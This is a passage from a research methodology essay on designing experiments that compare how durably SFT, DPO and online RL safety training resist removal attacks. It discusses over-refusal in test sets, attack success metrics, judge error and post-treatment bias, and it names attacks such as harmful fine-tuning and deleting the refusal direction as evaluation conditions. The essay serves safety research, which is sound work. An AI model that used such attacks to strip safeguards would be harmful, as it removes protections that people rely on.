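A test set can contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published study and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, one was clearly unacceptable to answer under the policy that the set was meant to reflect, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

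Harmless requests in a test set make models that refuse too much look safer. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are harmless. After an attack, two models each answer half of the 80 harmful requests, but one answers all the harmless ones and the other refuses them. Their attack success rates (ASRs) are 60% and 40%, even though they refuse harmful requests equally often. This could matter in comparisons of training methods, since the SFT models of Nguyen, Dras and Naseem refused more harmless requests than their ORPO models did. Researchers can avoid the problem by removing harmless requests or by scoring refusals of them separately as over-refusal.

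### Summary measures of durability

Researchers can either average scores like StrongREJECT's or convert each one to yes or no. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that harmfulness lies on a continuum, because a fine-tuned Mistral model's answers were only mildly toxic on average but occasionally very toxic. The choice can change which model ranks as more harmful. If one model gives a vague answer scored 0.5 to every request, its average is 0.5, but its ASR is zero when success requires more than 0.5. A model that refuses 70% of requests and answers the rest fully has a lower average, 0.3, but a higher ASR, 30%. Frequent vague help and occasional detailed help can also produce the same average.

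Researchers must also choose between the final rate of harmful answers and the increase caused by the attack:

| | Before the attack (%) | After the attack (%) | Increase (points) | Share of safe answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 5 | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| Model D | 30 | 65 | 35 | 50 |

C is better by 5 points on the final rate, but D is better by 20 points on the increase. As in the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, the model that started out less safe does better on the increase. Dividing the increase by the share of safe answers at the start narrows D's lead to 8 points. If a paper publishes the rates before and after the attack, readers can calculate the increase with or without this division.

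Measuring the increase in harmfulness removes the constant contribution of false positives if the judge's error rates are the same before and after the attack. The measured increase then equals the true increase times TPR − FPR. But attacks often change how a model writes, which may change the judge's error rates.

Another measure is the number of attack steps before the ASR passes a threshold, similar to the minutes in a safe's burglary rating. It uses more of the curve than a single endpoint does, but the result depends on the threshold. In the earlier example of crossing curves, model B passes 10% after 36 steps and model A after 38, so A looks slightly more durable. At a 50% threshold, B looks more durable because it lasts 80 steps and A only 60. A low threshold is also sensitive to false positives, since a judge with an FPR of 15% would put even a perfectly safe model above 10% before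 the attack began.

Some runs may never reach the threshold, as with one defended Zephyr model that Zloczower and colleagues tested. Leaving these runs out would make the method look less durable than it is, so researchers should record that the model's safety outlasted the attack.

Each of these measures needs to be paired with a measure of general ability, because a model's harmfulness score can rise simply because its answers get better, as happened with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *TamperBench*. Hossain and colleagues also found that a larger harmful data set made one attack more harmful but could reduce the model's abilities. Zloczower and colleagues describe three defences designed to make a model's general abilities collapse when someone trains it on harmful data, so that the attacker gains nothing useful. With such defences, a low ASR could mean either that the refusals survived or that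 the model no longer works.

Tests of ability also help researchers decide when to measure safety. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, harmful answers generally became more common over the first one or two passes through the data and less common later. Accuracy on the new task kept rising in nearly all cases, so users would probably choose the final version. By then, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Measuring safety after only one pass would have shown a loss that was mostly absent from the version people would use.

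## Designing an ablation that isolates the training method

An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. To isolate the training method, a researcher has to hold the data, base model, earlier training, attack and judge fixed, or vary them on purpose. Training strength is harder to control because most measures of it depend partly on the method.

### Setting up the experiment

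The researcher should start by writing down a question that specifies the methods, the attack and the outcome. For example, if a developer had this base model and this data, how would using online RL instead of SFT change the ASR after 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning? The researcher should also state the smallest difference that would matter, since the number of training runs needed depends on it.

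The experiment needs at least two base models from different families, because a ranking of alignment methods can reverse between them. Their pretraining text should be public so the researcher can search it for refusals and for the test requests. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) similarly searched 8.3 tebibytes of training text for OLMo 2 1B and removed 156 test documents that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. Such a search can miss paraphrases.

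A base model without earlier safety training is harder to find because developers now often add instruction data near the end of pretraining. Starting from an earlier checkpoint may avoid this. For OLMo 2 1B, the Allen Institute released one from just before the last 50 billion tokens. It is still worth measuring how often the chosen checkpoint refuses before post-training.

If the starting model almost never refuses, GRPO will rarely sample a refusal to reward, so every copy should first get the same short round of SFT on general instructions and a few refusals. The experiment then measures what each method adds after this warm-up. The researcher should also attack the warmed-up model to measure the baseline that all the methods share.

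All further training data should come from one pool of prompts, each with two answers and a judgment about which is better. Each arm of the experiment (a group of models that get the same treatment) uses the pool differently:

| Arm | What it takes from the pool |
|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts and preferred answers |
| DPO | Prompts, both answers and the judgments |
| Online RL | Prompts, plus a reward model trained on the judged pairs |
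| Bridging arm | Prompts, with answers from the RL-trained models |

The reward model should start from the same base model as the arms. A reward model built on a much stronger model would add knowledge that the SFT and DPO arms don't get.

Each method needs several training strengths and several seeds at each strength. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that runs differing only in their seed give a small, biased sample of the models a method can produce. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed, 24 used such runs to compare methods and another 24 used a single fixed seed. A researcher can follow Bethard's advice by drawing a new learning rate and batch size for each seed, from ranges chosen in advance. The results will vary more, but they will represent the method better because they depend less on one particular configuration.

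The researcher should choose the attacks, their budgets, the judge and the main outcome before seeing any results. A reasonable set of attacks would be SFT on harmful answers, ORPO on harmful answers, fine-tuning on harmless data, and deletion of the refusal direction. The attacker should get the same number of attempts on every model to find the most damaging settings, with the same limit on how much ability the model can lose. Afterwards, people should label a sample of answers from each arm, because a judge can make more errors on one method's answers than on another's.

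### What to match

The quantity that a researcher matches decides which question the experiment answers.

| Matched quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Compute | Which method gives more durable refusals for the same budget? |
| KL from the starting model | Which gives more durable refusals when both have moved the model equally far? |
| ASR before the attack | If two models look equally safe at release, which one stays safe for longer? |

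A researcher can set the compute before training, but the KL and the initial ASR are known only afterwards, and the method affects both. Statisticians call these post-treatment variables and generally warn against holding them equal when estimating a treatment's total effect.

Suppose the ASR after an attack is 80% minus 10 points for every unit of KL, and online RL lowers it by another 5 points independently of KL. At their usual settings, SFT reaches a KL of 4 and RL a KL of 2, so SFT ends at 40% and RL at 55%. A developer who switches from SFT to RL therefore gets an ASR 15 points higher. If a researcher instead tunes both methods to a KL of 3, SFT ends at 50% and RL at 45%, so RL's ASR is 5 points lower.

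Both figures are correct. The 15 points are RL's total effect, which combines a 20-point rise because RL moves the model less with a 5-point fall from everything else. Matching on KL removes the 20-point rise, so only the 5-point fall remains. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that controlling for a variable that carries part of a treatment's effect leaves only the part that bypasses it. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) treats this as a bias, which it is if a paper presents the 5-point fall as the effect of choosing RL.

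Besides blocking part of the effect, matching can introduce a separate error that *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) calls unintended bias. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* gives the example of an aggressive treatment that prevents some cases of kidney failure but doesn't change anyone's risk of a heart attack. Among patients whose kidneys fail, 30% of the treated and 24% of the untreated have a heart attack. The treatment looks harmful because the patients who develop kidney failure despite it are a different group from those who develop it without treatment.

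The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose a researcher trains 40 models with SFT and 40 with RL, and chance makes half of each group robust and half fragile. After the attack, robust models have an ASR of 40% and fragile ones 80%, whatever the method, so both groups average 60%. The researcher then compares only the models whose ASR was below 5% before the attack:

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
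| Robust models that qualify (of 20) | 18 | 18 |
| Fragile models that qualify (of 20) | 6 | 18 |
| Average ASR after the attack, qualifying models | 50% | 60% |

SFT now looks 10 points more durable, although the training method made no difference to how well any model withstood the attack. RL made the fragile models look safe before the attack more often than SFT did, so the comparison included more of them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups at the same value of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

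This mistake is common even among professional experimenters. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found the mistake in 35. The paper also shows that the resulting bias can go in any direction and be of any size.

Matching methods introduces selection when the researcher discards runs that missed the target. To avoid this, the researcher can use pilot runs to find a value of β that gives a KL of about 3, then train new models at that value and keep all of them. The result is the effect of changing the method and β together. A developer could also follow the rule "train until the ASR falls below 5%", so comparing two methods under it makes sense as long as the results include the runs that never get below 5%.

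Failed runs are the hardest to keep. If RL sometimes collapses during training, a reader may reasonably want to know how durable the refusals are when it works. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, offer a way to answer this without simply dropping the failures. The overall effect is an average of the effect where the treatment works and the effect where it fails, so

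$$\text{effect where RL works} = \frac{\text{overall effect} - \text{share failing} \times \text{effect where RL fails}}{\text{share working}}$$

Suppose RL lowers the ASR by 10 points overall and fails in 20% of runs. The researcher can't observe how the failed runs would have turned out with SFT, but may be able to argue that RL left their ASR between 0 and 20 points higher than SFT would have. RL then lowers the ASR by between 12.5 and 17.5 points in the runs where it works. This range is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and the paper should still report the overall effect first.

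### Curves over strength, or a single point

The best way out is usually to report results over a range of strengths. In the invented example, three settings per method might give these results:

| | Weak | Usual | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL with SFT | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| ASR after the attack with SFT (%) | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| KL with RL | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ASR after the attack with RL (%) | 65 | 55 | 45 |

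RL's curve runs 5 points below SFT's when plotted against KL, but above it everywhere when plotted by setting. Readers can use whichever comparison fits their question, and the researcher can plot the same models against compute or initial ASR without training more. Each point should average all the runs at that setting, so that nobody has to choose among them. The curves also show where the methods can't be compared. RL never exceeds a KL of 3 here, so we can't tell from these data how it would do at 6.

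Shenfeld and colleagues used curves like these to study forgetting. They kept only the models within two accuracy points of the best trade-off, a filter that tends to favour the method with more attempts. The settings they list allow up to 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so the filter probably helped SFT, but GRPO still forgot less.

Comparing methods at a single matched point can be reasonable, though. On a fixed budget, testing three strengths instead of one leaves a third as many seeds for each. A developer who will release one model cares about only one setting per method. Choosing a single main comparison in advance also leaves less room to pick a flattering part of the curve later.

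A researcher who can compare the methods at only one point should choose it based on the research question. Matching on KL suits comparisons between two versions of one algorithm, as when Sabbaghi and colleagues asked whether FRPO's objective helps at a given distance from the starting model. For comparing SFT with RL, it makes more sense to match compute, or to give each method its own best setting after the same number of pilot runs. The researcher should choose those settings without looking at post-attack results, then train new models with them.

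### The bridging arm

SFT and online RL differ in how they update the model and in the answers they train it on. The bridging arm partly separates these two differences. The researcher trains models with RL, collects their answers to the prompts in the pool, and uses SFT to train fresh copies of the warm-up model on those answers.

Suppose the ASR after the attack is 60% for ordinary SFT, 45% for the bridging arm and 40% for RL. Changing the answers while keeping SFT lowered the ASR by 15 points. The other 5 points come from other parts of RL, such as making low-scoring answers less likely and changing the training answers as the model improves. A developer could then get most of RL's benefit by applying SFT to another model's answers. If the bridging arm had ended at 58%, changing the answers would account for only 2 of the 20 points between SFT and RL.

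In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on forgetting, SFT on an RL-trained model's answers did as well as RL. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers generated throughout GRPO training, and the resulting models learned slightly less than the GRPO models and forgot slightly more. Both results suggest that the answers used for training matter more than the algorithm, at least for keeping old abilities.

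More arms can narrow down the cause further. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives that differ in whether the model trains on its own answers and whether it also learns from bad ones:

| | Good answers only | Good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model, and 1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on whichever of the model's latest answers were correct. On science questions, the two objectives in each row behaved alike, so learning from bad answers made little difference. It could matter more for refusals, because an attacker wants to bring the bad answers back.

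Chen and colleagues also tried a more efficient version of SFT, in which the current model generated new answers only at the start of each pass through the data. It caused little or no forgetting, and would make a useful extra arm between SFT on a fixed data set and online RL.

The main version of the bridging arm should keep every answer from the RL-trained models, including any that comply with harmful requests, because removing those would make the SFT data safer than the models that generated it. It is also better to sample several answers per prompt, since one answer shows little of the range an RL model would give.

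A controlled comparison can include online RL if every method gets the same starting model, prompts and judgments. Some researchers disagree because online RL generates its own data, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem left it out of their study partly for this reason. Giving RL and SFT the same answers would change what RL is. But the answers are a result of the method, like the KL divergence, so a researcher who wants the total effect shouldn't hold them fixed. The researcher can then use the bridging arm to estimate how much of the effect comes through the answers.

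Even then, one difference remains because the reward model has to score answers unlike any in the pool, and RL may reinforce its scoring errors. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring answers is a simple way to check for this.

### How many models and attacks

For a comparison of two methods, the number of seeds per arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

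where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a spread of 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 36 seeds per arm. A 20-point difference takes 9 and a 5-point difference 142. For very small numbers, the formula is too optimistic by a seed or two.

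A standard deviation of 15 points is realistic for an unstable method. RepNoise's results varied that much over three attack seeds, while BECON's standard deviation was below 2 points. If the two methods in a comparison had these spreads, 18 seeds per arm would be enough.

Training and the attack both contribute to the spread in results, and repeating the attack usually takes less compute than repeating the training. Suppose training seeds contribute a standard deviation of 9 points and attack seeds 12, for a combined standard deviation of 15. Attacking each model four times and averaging the results would cut the number of models needed per arm from 36 to 19, but raise the number of attacks from 36 to 76.

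A full design might have three methods, two data sets, three strengths, two base models and five seeds, which makes 180 models. With four attacks and 40 settings tried for each, that comes to 28,800 attack runs. At 300 test requests per run, the judge would score 8.64 million answers.

Five seeds per combination of data set, strength and base model is far fewer than the 36 given by the formula. With a spread of 15 points, five seeds can reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points within a single combination. But each method has 60 models in total, so the experiment can detect a difference of 8 points between methods if the effect is about the same in every combination. To detect that the effect differs between the two base models, that difference would have to be about 15 points.

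Most of the attack runs go into tuning. The researcher could tune each attack on one seed from each of the 36 combinations, which takes 5,760 runs, and then apply the best settings once to all 180 models, which takes another 720. The total, 6,480, is less than a quarter of the original number. This is a weaker search for each model's worst case, because the best settings for one seed may not be the best for another.

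A reduced design with one data set and three seeds needs 54 models and, with full tuning, 8,640 attack runs. It can detect an average difference of about 14 points, so it is a sensible first experiment if the researcher expects a large effect. It can't show whether the ranking depends on the data, which is a serious limitation because Ivison and colleagues found a large difference between PPO and DPO on only one of five data sets. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of how badly an unstable method can turn out.

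Training the bridging arm only at the usual strength adds 20 models to the full design. This seems a better use of compute than adding a fourth method, because the arm helps explain a difference between the methods already in the experiment.

### A published comparison measured against the design

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO is a relative of DPO that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. They concluded that PPO and DPO lead in safety and that ORPO is the weakest of the four. The study is more controlled than any comparison of released models, but it leaves several things free:

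| Part of the design | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Varied | PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO |
| Starting model | Fixed | LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions |
| Training data | Fixed for the four methods | The SFT baseline saw no safety data |
| Passes through the data | Fixed | Five |
| Learning rate | Left free | 10⁻⁶ for DPO and KTO, 8 × 10⁻⁶ for ORPO, 10⁻⁵ for PPO |
| Tuning | Left free | Only PPO's KL penalty |
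| Seeds | Left free | Confidence intervals resample prompts, not training runs |
| Judge | Fixed | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Removal attack | Absent | Ordinary harmful requests only |

The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, on two data sets not used in training. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, but without PPO.

| Method | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
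|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.9 | 2.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 11.0 | 2.4 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.3 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| ORPO | 41.6 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

DPO beats KTO by 18 and 32 points on the two data sets with LLaMA, but KTO beats DPO by about 26 points on both with Qwen2. Their order therefore reverses between the two models, although Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across them. PPO's high rank depends on LLaMA alone. ORPO's low rank is better supported because it comes last in every column, but its learning rate was eight times DPO's, and nobody knows how it would have done with tuning.

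Janiak and colleagues chose PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that. They did not look for a similar limit for the other methods. Part of PPO's good balance between safety and false refusals may therefore come from this tuning.

The SFT model answered 58.1% of the BeaverTails requests and 91.3% of the DataAdvisor requests unsafely. These rates are weak evidence about SFT as a method, because the model never saw any safety data. The setup does isolate the effect of adding safety preferences, which Janiak and colleagues say was their aim. A fair comparison of the methods would continue training the SFT model on the preferred answers from the same preference data.

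The judge probably did not cause the large gaps. It agreed with people on 98.4% of the verdicts about unsafe answers, though those answers came from four other models. Different AI judges agreed about safety at least 97.5% of the time on answers from the SFT and DPO models. Nobody checked the judge separately on answers from the PPO, KTO and ORPO models.

The results are therefore evidence about how often these models answer harmful requests as trained. Testing how durable their safety is would require attacking the models, ideally after training multiple models with each method, using several seeds and learning rates.

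### From small experiments to large pipelines

Companies train much larger models on mixed data in several stages, so the method that wins a small, clean experiment may not win in practice. Open pipelines allow a more realistic test. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining in the original order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They used the Allen Institute's original run as the control and put both models through the official post-training (SFT, DPO and two stages of RL) with the same data, order and seeds.

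That study tested whether a model's predictions reveal which documents it was trained on, so its results are not about safety. The same procedure would work just as well for comparing training methods. A researcher could rerun OLMo 2's post-training with SFT on the preferred answers in place of DPO, leave the later RL stages unchanged, and then attack both the original final model and the new one.

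Banaei and colleagues also show that a closely matched control makes it easier to detect what a model was trained on. They needed 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on them when the control was the matching run, 14 when it was a run with a different seed, and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before the final stage of pretraining. To keep the conditions the same, they post-trained the control themselves instead of using the Institute's published chat model. A study of durability should also post-train its control under the same conditions as the model it tests.

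A small experiment that is too simple can also give the wrong answer about which method forgets more. Chen and colleagues first simulated SFT and RL with a model that could represent only one cluster of answers. When both versions reached the same performance on a new task, the SFT version had lost 64% of its overlap with the old task and the RL version 70%. With two clusters, RL forgot less, as it does in real language models. But some results do hold across model sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting for SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

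Later training stages add further doubt. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents survived post-training, but the correlation between each document pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. If refusals behave similarly, a method's average advantage could survive later stages even though the model ends up refusing different requests. This is only an analogy, and later stages could also erase the whole advantage of a safety stage in the middle of a pipeline.

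A small ablation is therefore most useful for making predictions. If RL lowers the ASR by 15 points in the ablation, and most of that drop comes from the answers, the next step is to change that one stage in an open pipeline and see whether the ASR falls there too. If the results agree at two model sizes, that would be a good reason to expect the same in a company's pipeline with similar stages.

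### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a comparison of training methods only if the paper includes at least the following:

- the exact starting checkpoint, what its developers disclose about its training data, and how often it refuses before the experiment begins
- the number of prompts, answers, judgments and tokens each method used, with the share that concerned safety
- every setting for every method, how many settings the researchers tried, and which results they used to choose among them
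- the compute for each method, including the generation and scoring of answers, and the KL from the starting model, with its direction, the prompts used, and whether it is per token or per answer
- the result of every training run and attack run, including failed ones, with training seeds and attack seeds listed separately
- each attack's data, steps and number of trials, and the limit on lost ability
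- the ASR before and after each attack, along with general ability and the refusal rate on harmless requests
- the judge's error rates for each method, before and after the attack, and the number of labelled answers behind them
- which comparison the researchers chose as the main one before they saw the results

Most of these steps only require keeping records. The labels for the judge and the repeated runs cost money, and researchers who can't afford them should report how large a difference their experiment could have detected.
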